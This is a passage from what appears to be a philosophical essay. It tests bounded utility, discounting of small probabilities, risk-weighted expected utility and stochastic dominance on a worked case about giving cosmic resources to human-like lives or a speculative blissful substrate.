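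The allocation is also far less sensitive to credence. The substrate still gets nothing if the credence is below one in a trillion, because moving even a tiny amount of resources to it would not raise expected value. Above that point, its share grows slowly instead of jumping to 100%. With *B* at 1, raising the credence from one in a billion to one in a thousand only triples the share, from 7 × 10^−12 to 2 × 10^−11.

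With an upper limit on value, rival substrates also stop displacing one another. The second would get about 3 × 10^−23 of the resources, less than a single star's worth. An endless list of such proposals would together get barely more than the first alone. This is an advantage over maximizing expected value, which has no best option when the list is endless.

If the civilization must give all its resources to either the substrate or human-like lives, the substrate is the better choice once *B* passes about one million. At that level, the best divided plan would still give the substrate only 0.0014% of the resources, so a rule against splitting them could greatly change the allocation.

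Applying the same curve separately to each kind of mind gives nearly the same answer as long as the substrate is one kind. But if engineers can make many varieties of it, each with its own limit, then with *B* at 1 each variety should get a tiny share of the universe, and about 70 billion varieties would take all of it. A limit on each kind therefore protects human-like lives only if there aren't too many kinds, and nobody knows how different two blissful experiences have to be to count as separate kinds.

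### Adding the rest of the universe

Now suppose the rest of the universe holds a fixed amount of value *G* that the civilization can't affect, and the limit applies to everything together. Another simple curve with a limit of 1 is

*u* = (*v* + *G*)/(*v* + *G* + *B*).

Creating an amount *v* on top of the background *G* raises utility in proportion to *v*/(*v* + *G* + *B*). For human-like lives, this is 1/(1 + *G* + *B*). For the substrate, it is 10^12/(10^12 + *G* + *B*), multiplied by the one-in-a-million credence. With no background and *B* = 1, human-like lives are better, at one half compared with about one millionth for the substrate. The two are equal when *G* + *B* is one million, and above that it is better to give everything to the substrate. When the background is large, human-like lives barely raise utility, while the substrate's trillion could still raise it most of the remaining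 way to the limit.

If the civilization can split its resources, the best share to give the substrate on this curve is about 2 × 10^−9 when *G* + *B* is 1, 0.1% when *G* + *B* is a million, and 100% when *G* + *B* is about a billion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the general version of this point while examining whether limits on value would make many possible futures nearly as good as the best one. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite, so vast numbers of alien civilizations very likely exist. Whatever Earth's civilization does then makes only a tiny proportional difference to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so even if the value of the whole universe were limited, people would in practice choose as if it were not.

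In the worked case, one unit is the value of a whole reachable universe full of human-like lives. A background of a million units is therefore very large, though still possible in a large enough universe. If the background were infinite, every option would have a utility of exactly 1, so the curve would give no reason to choose one over another.

However, this argument depends on the shape of the curve. On the exponential curve, the shortfall from the limit is

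exp(−(*v* + *G*)/*B*) = exp(−*G*/*B*) × exp(−*v*/*B*).

On the exponential curve, a fixed background multiplies every option's shortfall by the same number, exp(−*G*/*B*), so it can't change which option is best. With *B* at 1, the substrate gets 1.4 × 10^−11 of the resources whether the rest of the universe is empty or holds a billion units. A change counts as small only if it is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, which grows with the background on the fractional curve but stays at *B* on the exponential one. Both curves start at 0 and flatten out at 1, and it is hard to think of a moral reason to prefer one shape to the other. Yet with *B* at 1 and a background of a billion units, the fractional curve gives the substrate everything, while the exponential curve gives it a quarter of a galaxy.

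### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

A choice violates separability if it depends on value that nobody can affect. In the standard example, the best future is the one with the highest average well-being. Whether it is good to have a happy child today then depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so a couple would need to know about life in ancient Egypt to make the decision carefully.

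Wilkinson uses this example to object to limits on utility. The objection relies on Background Independence, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so after the same amount of value is added to every possible outcome of both. The fractional curve violates this principle. With *B* at 1 and an all-or-nothing choice, a civilization that believed the background was 900,000 units would choose human-like lives. If astronomers then found another 200,000 units in galaxies that nobody could ever visit, it would have to switch to the substrate. Beckstead and Thomas give a less exotic example, in which people today could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. They argue that it would be absurd to call this trivial because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

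Wilkinson lists concave and bounded utility functions among the proposals that violate Background Independence. The exponential curve is an exception, as the calculation above shows. Even an uncertain background doesn't change the ranking of options under this curve, provided the background is independent of whether the civilization's own plans succeed.

Beckstead and Thomas have another case that catches the exponential curve as well. With *B* at 1, suppose there is a 1% chance that a distant civilization creates 30 units of value. Earth's civilization has two options:

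- It can create 30 units with a probability of 10^−14, in circumstances where the distant civilization creates nothing.
- It can create 30 trillion units with a probability of 1%, in exactly the circumstances where the distant civilization succeeds.

The larger project would add a trillion times as much value and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. But it succeeds only when the universe is already very close to the limit. Under the exponential curve, it therefore adds less than 10^−15 to expected utility, while the smaller project adds about 10^−14 and so ranks higher.

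This kind of link between near and far is quite likely for engineered minds. If a substrate can feel bliss here, it can presumably feel bliss in other galaxies, and other civilizations may have built it. Suppose they have built enough to produce 14 units of bliss if the substrate can feel it. On the exponential curve with *B* at 1, Earth's civilization should then build none, because those 14 units already exist in every case where its own substrate would feel bliss. Such a substrate could produce 14 units from only about a quarter of one galaxy.

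The Saturation View limits how much distant lives reduce the value of local ones, because only similar lives have this effect. But distant copies of the same hedonium would be as similar as possible, so they would still reduce the value of local copies.

How bad this is depends on whether distant events should matter at all. In the Great Escape case, it seemed reasonable to care more about humanity's survival if there is nobody else in the universe. Someone who shares that reaction already accepts that the value of what happens here depends to some extent on distant galaxies. But it is much harder to accept that a discovery about places nobody can reach could determine whether a civilization creates any human-like lives at all.

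### Limiting only the difference a civilization makes

A civilization could leave the rest of the universe out of its calculation by applying the limit only to the difference it makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this violates stochastic dominance, because the rule can recommend one option even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

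For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to hold 2 units of value or none. A steady plan adds 2 units in either case. A selective plan adds nothing if the rest of the universe holds 2 units, and 5 units if it holds none.

| Value elsewhere | Probability | Total with the steady plan | Total with the selective plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 5 |

The steady plan leaves the universe with an even chance of 2 or 4 units, while the selective plan gives it an even chance of 2 or 5, which is better for the universe. But an exponential limit on the difference the civilization makes, with *B* at 1, gives the steady plan an expected utility of 0.86 and the selective plan only 0.50. A civilization that follows this rule chooses the steady plan because it dislikes the risk of making no difference, even though taking that risk would leave the universe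 no worse off.

*Better difference-making views* suggests some repairs. One is to sort the possible totals before comparing them, worst with worst and best with best. Here, 2 is compared with 2 and 4 with 5, so the selective plan wins. Another is to stop treating inaction as the baseline for every comparison. But repairing the views creates a new problem for most of them, because the ranking of two options can then depend on whether a third is available. These repaired views may also support some risky bets even more strongly than expected value does, which would defeat the purpose of a limit in the worked case.

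### Counting goods and bads together or separately

Real futures contain suffering as well as happiness, so anyone who sets a limit must decide when to apply it. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish joint aggregation, which subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the result, from separate aggregation, which applies the curve to each before subtracting.

They compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. On the exponential curve with *B* at 2, joint aggregation gives the first future 0.99 and the second 0.92. Separate aggregation gives the first only 0.60, because its goods are already close to their limit while its one unit of bad counts almost in full.

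MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate aggregation more natural, but it has startling results when the limit is low. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" that stays within the solar system, has the good things people want today in abundance and lacks the worst flaws of current societies. Suppose this utopia gets halfway to an upper limit of 1. Now suppose civilization spreads to all 10^22 stars in the affectable universe and uses its resources perfectly, except for one part in 10^22 that goes to something bad. The same share of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. The goods count for almost exactly 1. If the curve treats goods and bads alike, the one star system's worth of bads counts for −0.5, which cancels half the value of the future.

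This extreme sensitivity comes from setting the limit at the scale of one star. If *B* is 1 in the units of the worked case, the scale is the whole reachable universe, and a bad fraction of 10^−22 lowers the total by only about 10^−22. A civilization can avoid this sensitivity by raising the limit, but a higher limit also gives the substrate a larger share.

Joint aggregation avoids this oversensitivity to tiny amounts of suffering, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find other faults in it. Suppose *N* units of good exactly balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods then has a net value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would turn it into a mostly great future. It seems wrong that one star could make so much difference to a universe that contains a million galaxies of bads.

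Setting a lower limit on bads causes problems whether goods and bads are aggregated separately or jointly. If a world is so full of suffering that it is near the limit, separate aggregation can imply that we should add any amount of further suffering in exchange for a small amount of good. Joint aggregation can imply that we should accept a coin flip between vastly more suffering and just enough good to balance what is already there. Without a lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of an excellent one, and the view may imply that extinction is preferable.

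The exponential curve has no lower limit, so the worked case is very sensitive to the possibility of agony. Suppose *B* is 1, aggregation is joint, and there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance that the substrate yields −10^12. That chance is only a millionth of the chance of bliss, but it would halve the substrate's best share. If agony is instead a tenth as likely as bliss, the share falls by a factor of 12. Under expected value, the substrate would still get everything in both cases. This caution may make the exponential curve attractive to anyone worried about filling galaxies with a mind that nobody understands, but the curve also lets extremely improbable disasters dominate other choices.

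### Timidity and the choice of *B*

Any upper limit on value leads to timidity, even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two coin flips. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra years of happy life, so the first flip is better. Since both gambles are coin flips, distrust of tiny probabilities can't justify this verdict.

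Another of their examples starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save ten times as many lives, but it would fail 1% of the time and then save only 999. Each further adjustment multiplies the usual number by ten and takes away one more life when the machine fails. After 1,000 adjustments, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every adjustment looks like an obvious improvement, but if saving 1,000 lives is already close to the limit, the final machine is worse than the original.

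Even with an upper limit on value, it can be better to act on an unlikely possibility. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a happy history, with a small chance that a conspiracy has hidden a miserable past. If the records are accurate, the world's value is already near the limit, so a policy that modestly benefits everyone adds almost nothing. A policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, can therefore be better.

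A similar problem can arise in the earlier case of settlers elsewhere who might create a trillion units of value. Suppose their chance of success is already 999,999 in a million, and a civilization can make it certain by giving up all the human-like lives it could create. On the exponential curve with *B* at 1, those lives add to utility only if the settlers fail, so they raise expected utility by 0.63 millionths, while guaranteeing success raises it by one millionth. On this curve, the civilization should give up all those lives for a one-in-a-million change in probability, which is very close to what the limit was supposed to prevent.

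These examples show that setting an upper limit on value has consequences beyond refusing a single strange bet. Unlimited expected value also produces plenty of odd results, so the examples don't show that a limit is worse.

The value of *B* is the hardest thing to justify. One way to set it is to ask what chance of the best imaginable future would be as good as a certainty of human-like lives. On the exponential curve, someone who answers "one in two" has a *B* of 1.4, and someone who answers "one in a million" has a *B* of a million. But that question is almost the same as the one in the worked case, so anyone who sets *B* this way records the odds they would accept without justifying them.

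A theory of what makes lives valuable could provide an independent reason for a limit. The Saturation View offers such a reason, since a person might care about variety without having thought about gambles. But someone would have to work out how many different experiences are possible before the view could give a specific limit. Defining the limit as a fraction of what the reachable universe could hold would be worse, because the limit would then change whenever astronomers revised their estimates of the reachable universe's size.

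MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a limit high enough to avoid the problem with tiny amounts of bad behaves almost as if there were no limit, and loses the intuition that made limits attractive, that a common-sense utopia is already a great success. To respect that intuition, *B* would have to be about 10^−22 in the units of the worked case. The substrate would then get about a fifty-billionth of one star, but human-like lives would have little use for the other galaxies either, since a handful of stars would bring total value almost to its maximum. At the other extreme, a *B* of 72 billion gives the substrate everything.

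A civilization could spread its credence over several values of *B*, but it would need a common scale to compare them. Suppose it is 99% confident that *B* is 1 and 1% confident that there is no limit, and it uses a scale on which the first small amount of value counts equally on both views. The substrate's expected value on the unlimited view is still 10^6, and 1% of that is 10,000. Human-like lives are worth less than 1 on the same scale, so the substrate again gets all the resources.

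## Ignoring or down-weighting small probabilities

A civilization can also leave value unlimited and change how it treats probabilities. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people considering the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected payoff, should ignore very improbable outcomes, however much they would pay. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines the main versions of this idea. In the simplest version, someone removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and maximizes expected value.

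### Where to put the threshold

The naturalist Buffon set his threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day. He thought sensible people ignore that risk, although it adds up to about 3.6% a year. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, which by his figures was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours and a 37-year-old's. He didn't think that difference would worry anyone.

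*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) argues that people who maximize expected utility will sometimes end up needlessly poor and close to death. Monton concludes that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to Kosonen, his own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. That chance is actually about one in 1.1 quadrillion, but the difference doesn't matter here.

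The worked case uses a credence of one in a million, which lies between these thresholds. The last column of the table adds the rival substrates from earlier, which have credences of one in a trillion and one in 10^18.

| Threshold | Who gets everything in the worked case | Who gets everything with the rivals added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Human-like lives | Human-like lives |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Human-like lives | Human-like lives |
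| About 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | The substrate | The second substrate |

A threshold stops the list of rivals from going on forever. But if it is as low as Monton's, all the resources go to the least credible candidate above it, which is a million times less credible than the substrate in the worked case.

Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason. He would call a threshold of one half irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable. Nicholas Smith, who defended discounting in 2014, holds that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. He also allows a threshold lower than every probability in a decision with finitely many possible outcomes. The worked case has two outcomes, so Smith's rule might leave the substrate with everything. Kosonen points out that a personal threshold makes more sense for someone's own preferences than for judging which prospect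 is morally better. A civilization dividing up galaxies faces the moral question, and its members may have thresholds that differ by a factor of 200 billion.

The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to base a more principled cutoff on an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. Any sharp cutoff also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Suppose we have a credence of 1.01 in 10,000 that one substrate would yield 100,000 units of value, and a credence of 0.99 in 10,000 that another would yield 10^30. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would give all the resources to the first substrate, no matter how much more value the second could yield.

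### One outcome or a thousand

Suppose the threshold is one in 100 million, so that the substrate's one-in-a-million chance counts. Now suppose the engineers haven't settled the details, and the finished substrate will follow one of 1,000 designs, all equally likely and equally good. The outcome "design 1 gets built and has extreme value" has a credence of one in a billion, as does the matching outcome for each of the other designs, so all 1,000 fall below the threshold. A civilization that lists these outcomes separately will ignore them all and give the substrate nothing, even though it would give the substrate everything if it listed them as a single outcome.

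The same trick works against Monton's threshold. It takes about two billion separate outcomes, which 31 yes-or-no details about the hardware are enough to produce. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) thinks theories that ignore improbable states cannot avoid depending in this way on how outcomes are described.

Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by how good they are, so that two outcomes count as different only if someone prefers one to the other. The 1,000 equally good successes then merge into one. But if each design were slightly better than the last, they would separate again. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which grouping by value doesn't help. A player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large *N*. If *N* is 20,000, the player gains about $10,000 on average and can lose at most $1, yet every result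 has a probability below one in 10,000. A civilization that spreads its credence smoothly over all possible moral weights has this problem in an extreme form, because each exact weight has a probability of zero.

Simple discounting also treats a free one-in-a-million chance of a benefit as worthless. Kosonen shows, with an example that uses a threshold of 3%, that letting small probabilities break ties isn't enough to repair the view.

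| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| *B* | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

*B* is never worse than *A* and is better in state 2. But after the discounter deletes the $100 outcomes and rescales the rest, *A* is worth $5.05 and *B* only $5. Because these values differ, no tie-breaker applies, and the discounter chooses *A*.

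Another repair is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. In the table, this removes states 2 and 3 for both options, and the tiebreaker then correctly favors *B*. But if someone groups states again for each pair of options, their preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random, and states with a probability below 2% are ignored. Option *A* pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, *B* always pays $10, and *C* pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. *A* beats *B* because its 2% chance of $1,000 meets the threshold. *B* beats *C* because *C*'s 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored. But *C* beats *A*. The two options pay the same on a 1 but not on a 2, so these numbers are now separate states of 1% each. Both are ignored, and on every other number *C* pays $1 while *A* pays nothing.

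### Trimming the tails

Tail discounting avoids these problems. Someone using it ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a slice of probability equal to the threshold at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. Only the order of the outcomes matters, so splitting one success into a thousand changes nothing. With a threshold of one in 100 million, the civilization removes 1% of the substrate's one-in-a-million chance, leaving an expected value of 990,000, while Buffon's threshold removes the whole chance.

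A similar version keeps the extreme outcomes but treats them as only as good or bad as the most extreme outcome whose probability isn't negligible. Both versions become less strict if the civilization considers the total value of the universe, because a reasonable chance that somebody else has created a trillion units of value makes the probability of a total that large non-negligible. Kosonen also describes variants that avoid this effect by considering only changes from a baseline.

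Trimming is much less effective when the civilization spreads its credence over a whole distribution of weights. In the earlier lognormal example with a median weight of 1 and a mean of 23 billion, Buffon's threshold lowers the mean to about 16 million, so the substrate still gets everything. No threshold would change this, because the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. For every weight of 1/*w* that remains after trimming, a weight of *w* is equally likely, and the two average more than 1. For human-like lives to get the resources under Buffon's threshold, the median weight would have to be below about one 16-millionth.

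Tail discounting therefore protects human-like lives only if the civilization is nearly certain that the substrate matters much less than those lives do. The worked case assumes that certainty, because the substrate is worth 0 unless it is worth a trillion. A civilization that is unsure about engineered minds might not have that certainty.

### Each decision, each galaxy or the whole allocation

If the substrate works either in every galaxy or in none, the credence that it works is one in a million both for a single galaxy and for all 20 billion together, so applying the threshold to either gives the same result.

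It matters a great deal whether the chances are independent. Suppose the settlers of each galaxy can try a different substrate, with its own one-in-a-million chance of producing 50 units of value there (a trillion divided by 20 billion galaxies). If they all apply Buffon's threshold separately, they choose human-like lives, and the total value is 1. If they all tried their substrates, about 20,000 galaxies would succeed, and the total would almost certainly be close to a million.

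In Kosonen's asteroid example, many defence systems each have a negligible chance of stopping an asteroid, but together they would very probably stop it. If every operator ignores the small chance, the asteroid hits. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen makes the related point that discounting for each individual can conflict with discounting for the population. When someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd, for instance, the risk to each person may be negligible even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

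In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind for repeated choices. A civilization using Buffon's threshold would run a one-in-20,000 risk of ruin for a trivial gain. If it did so 100,000 times, ruin would be more than 99% likely. Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Most people seem to think about seat belts this way, since a single drive is very unlikely to kill anyone but a lifetime of driving carries a real risk. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

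The reply suggests applying the threshold to the whole allocation, which seems right for a civilization that decides everything at once. But this also implies that a settler alone in the universe should ignore a one-in-a-million chance, while one of 20 billion settlers should take it, even if the settlers can never affect one another and their chances are independent. Kosonen thinks this may be a worse violation of separability than those of other theories, which arise when distant outcomes are correlated with local ones.

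### Paying to prevent a discovery

Evaluating choices together doesn't answer Kosonen's main objection, a money pump that exploits discounters' violation of the independence axiom. According to this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Mixing shrinks every probability in a prospect, so it can push one of them below the threshold. The argument below uses the numbers from the worked case and Buffon's threshold.

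1. The civilization plans to fill the universe with human-like lives, which are worth 1 for certain. A laboratory is about to test the substrate, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a positive result. A positive result would raise the credence in the substrate's extreme value to one in 1,000, and a negative result would lower it to zero. Before the test, the credence is therefore one in a million.
2. After a positive result, the credence would be above the threshold. The substrate would have an expected value of a billion, and the civilization would switch to it.
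3. The civilization can foresee this. Before the test, it ignores the one-in-a-million chance of gaining a trillion, but it counts the chance of almost one in 1,000 of switching and ending up with an empty universe. Letting the test go ahead is therefore worth about 0.999.
4. Someone offers to destroy the laboratory in return for a ten-thousandth of all resources, about 2 million galaxies. Accepting leaves the civilization with 0.9999 for certain, so it accepts.

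The civilization could have had 1 for certain by refusing the offer and then disregarding a positive result. Instead, it gave up 2 million galaxies to protect itself from its own later choice.

One reply is that people shouldn't think ahead. A myopic civilization sees nothing to gain from destroying the laboratory, so it keeps its galaxies. But Kosonen describes a reversed version in which myopic people pay to move to the safer plan and later switch back. They end up with their original plan but have lost the payment.

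A more serious reply is that the civilization could be resolute, which means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. It would let the test go ahead and keep its human-like lives even after a positive result. Kosonen thinks a discounter could accept that conclusion, but not what resoluteness implies when the improbable outcome is a loss. Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below 2% has a 98% chance of getting $1. Otherwise, they must choose between getting nothing and flipping a coin, which wins them $1 on heads and loses them $1 million on tails. Beforehand, the total probability of the loss is only 1%, so they ignore it, and the best plan is to flip the coin. If the choice arises, the chance of losing $1 million is 50%, but a resolute discounter flips anyway, and would do so for a loss of any size.

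The civilization could try to avoid paying in other ways. It could adopt a rule against choices that lead to plans it would reject, but both of its options lead to such plans, so the rule doesn't help it choose. It could refuse to pay for anything it could keep for free. That works here, but in a version with two offers, the civilization would pay twice as much as necessary. A broader rule against any plan it could carry out for less solves that case too, but after a tiny change in the probabilities, the rule no longer prevents the extra payment.

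The objection that nobody will sell laboratory demolitions to a galactic civilization doesn't apply to the coin example, which needs no swindler. A discounter who could commit to the coin flip in advance would do so willingly. Expected value maximizers with unlimited values also face money pumps, as the earlier argument about Blue and Green showed, but that argument requires infinitely many possible results, and this one requires only three. For an allocation, I think step 3 is the most worrying part. A civilization that is unsure which minds matter should want better evidence, and this one would give up millions of galaxies to avoid it.

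Kosonen describes another money pump, in which a discounter pays a fixed price to raise a probability very slightly, from just below the threshold to just above it. This pump is less serious because the discounter at least gets something in return. Giving less weight to probabilities slightly above the threshold would lower the price.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Beckstead and Thomas also consider risk aversion as a way to avoid recklessness. The philosopher Lara Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, has no threshold. Someone lists the possible values from worst to best, *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on. They start with the worst value, which they are sure to get at least, and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

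*v*₁ + *r*(probability of at least *v*₂) × (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + *r*(probability of at least *v*₃) × (*v*₃ − *v*₂) + …

The function rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 25 instead of 50.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the substrate in the worked case is worth (10^−6)² × 10^12 = 1, the same as human-like lives. If its value were ten times higher, it would be worth 10 and would get all the resources. Expected value maximizers switch to the substrate when its possible value passes a million, and this risk-averse civilization switches when it passes a trillion. A more cautious function would raise this threshold, but as long as *r*(*p*) is above zero for every positive *p*, some finite value is enough to make the civilization switch.

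Risk weighting does not lead to a compromise between the two options either. If the substrate gets a share *x* and would yield *W* with all the resources, the allocation is worth 1 + *x* × (*r*(*p*)*W* − 1). This is linear in *x*, so the best share is again 0% or 100%, except when *r*(*p*)*W* = 1 and all shares are equally good.

Each rival substrate was assigned a value of 1/*p*², so squaring the probabilities makes them all tie with human-like lives. A slightly different function breaks all the ties at once.

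| Function | First substrate | Second substrate | Third substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (expected value) | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| *p*^1.9 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| *p*² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *p*^2.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Nobody can tell by introspection whether their attitude to risk has an exponent of 1.9 or 2.1. With an exponent of 1.9, the civilization keeps moving to less and less credible substrates, as it would if it maximized expected value.

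Risk weighting has a larger effect when credence is spread over a distribution of moral weights. In the Pareto distributions described earlier, squaring the probabilities has the same effect as doubling the exponent. A distribution with exponent 1 has an infinite mean, but its risk-weighted value is 2. With exponent 1/2, the value remains infinite. The value of the lognormal substrate falls from its mean weight of 23 billion to about 24,000, which is still large enough for it to receive all the universe's resources.

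It also favors spreading resources among substrates. In the earlier example of a million equally likely candidates, exactly one of which would yield a trillion, an even split and a bet on one candidate had the same expected value. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the split is still worth a million, but the bet is worth only 1.

Buchak's theory also violates the independence axiom. Kosonen notes that people who reject the axiom for other reasons might avoid the money pumps by being resolute, which isn't a plausible solution for discounters.

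### Tiny credences in extreme suffering

Someone who ignores very small probabilities ignores improbable disasters as well as improbable triumphs. Barrington objects that, below the threshold, such a person is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad result and a far worse one. Under Buffon's threshold, a civilization would accept a one-in-20,000 chance of filling the universe with agony in return for any guaranteed improvement. Using small probabilities only to break ties wouldn't prevent this, because the guaranteed improvement means the options aren't tied.

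The rule is most dangerous when the probability of bliss is just above the threshold and the probability of agony is just below it. Suppose the substrate has a 2-in-10,000 chance of yielding a trillion units of value and a 0.9-in-10,000 chance of yielding minus 10 trillion. Its expected value is about minus 700 million. A civilization using Buffon's threshold would ignore the chance of agony and give the substrate all its resources. A civilization using Monton's threshold would count both chances and give it none.

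Risk weighting has the opposite effect. The formula starts from the worst outcome, so with *r*(*p*) = *p*² a small chance of disaster gets about twice its usual weight, while a small chance of bliss is weighted by the square of its probability. The substrate whose possible value is ten times higher is then worth 10. Adding a one-in-a-trillion chance of equally intense agony, which is a millionth of the chance of bliss, lowers its worth to −10.

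That is a strong safeguard against building minds that nobody understands. But a risk-averse civilization would also sacrifice more than an expected value maximizer to avoid remote disasters. Suppose its human-like lives carry a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to agony worth minus a trillion. Under expected value, creating those lives is exactly as good as leaving the universe empty. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², creating them is worth −1, so the empty universe is better. People who adopted risk weighting to keep tiny probabilities from determining their choices may not welcome this.

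### Chances and credences about moral weight

Buffon and Condorcet took their thresholds from death rates, and Monton takes his from coin flips, so each probability rests on a known frequency or mechanism. The worked case's one-in-a-million credence came from multiplying six guesses of one in ten. If each guess were one in four, the product would be one in 4,096, and Buffon's threshold would no longer exclude the substrate. If each were one in 400, the product would fall below even Monton's threshold. Guesses about consciousness and welfare could easily be that far off.

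Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a reason for discounting that fits such cases better than death rates do. It argues that evidence is often too imprecise to determine a very small probability, and that this can sometimes justify treating the probability as zero. Evidence about moral weight does seem to be this imprecise, but rounding to zero is a less convincing response. If the evidence can't distinguish a credence of one in a billion from one in a thousand, it gives no special support to zero, and in the worked case even one in a billion would be a thousand times the credence needed to favor the substrate.

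The resolution argument also applies to only some of the beliefs that make up the credence. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that digital minds will never be sentient, since nobody knows of a physical reason why they couldn't be. It would therefore be hard to defend ignoring digital minds altogether, but easier to defend ignoring the possibility that they have a trillionfold moral weight, because that requires much more than sentience.

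The original complaint about long shots applies to credences as much as to chances, because a universe given over to the substrate will almost certainly be worth nothing whether the doubt is about a coin or about consciousness. Unlike a gambler who loses a coin flip, however, a civilization that filled the universe with the wrong kind of matter might never find out. Part of its doubt is also moral, for instance about whether equal pleasures count equally in every kind of mind, and no one can work out from a table of death rates how small a credence in a moral claim has to be before they may disregard it.

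## Stochastic dominance and uncertainty about the rest of the universe

A civilization that can't justify a threshold for small probabilities could adopt a much weaker rule. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that an option is irrational only if another available option stochastically dominates it. Every other choice is rational, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. Refusing the substrate seems permissible under this rule, but it may become stochastically dominated if the civilization is unsure enough about how much value exists in places it can never reach.

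### What the rule forbids

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails.

| | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 1/2 | 0 |
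| Tails ticket | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. For any sum, the Tails ticket gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, so it is hard to see what could justify choosing the Heads ticket. Under both expected utility theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory, people should avoid dominated options.

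In the worked case, human-like lives are certain to reach a value of 1 but cannot reach a trillion. The substrate has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a trillion and otherwise falls short of 1. Neither option dominates, so the civilization may choose either. It may also divide its resources in any proportion, because giving the substrate a larger share lowers the guaranteed value and raises the highest possible value.

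Used this way, the rule permits far too much. It would let a rescuer prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) thinks it absurd to leave a choice undefined whenever neither option dominates. Tarsney answers that the rule becomes much stricter once people account for everything their choice doesn't affect.

### Methuselah's box

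Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, and either seems reasonable.

Now suppose that after Methuselah chooses, a magic box will add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his total, often thousands. He can no longer guarantee himself 100 happy years. The safe option gives him a 50% chance of at least that many, and the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so it now stochastically dominates the safe option.

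For a civilization, the counterpart of the box is the background value that its choice can't affect. Tarsney argues that people should ultimately care about how well things turn out rather than the difference they make. On that view, a civilization should compare totals for the whole universe, and nobody knows how much value the rest of it contains.

### The test for the substrate

Let *G* be the unknown background value, which we assume for now is independent of whether the substrate works. As before, *p* is the credence that the substrate works and *W* is its value if it does. For any level of total value *x*, we can compare each option with leaving the reachable universe empty.

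Human-like lives add 1 for certain, so they lift the total to *x* when the background falls short by no more than 1. The substrate lifts the total to *x* when it works and the background falls short by no more than *W*. The substrate therefore dominates if, for every *x*,

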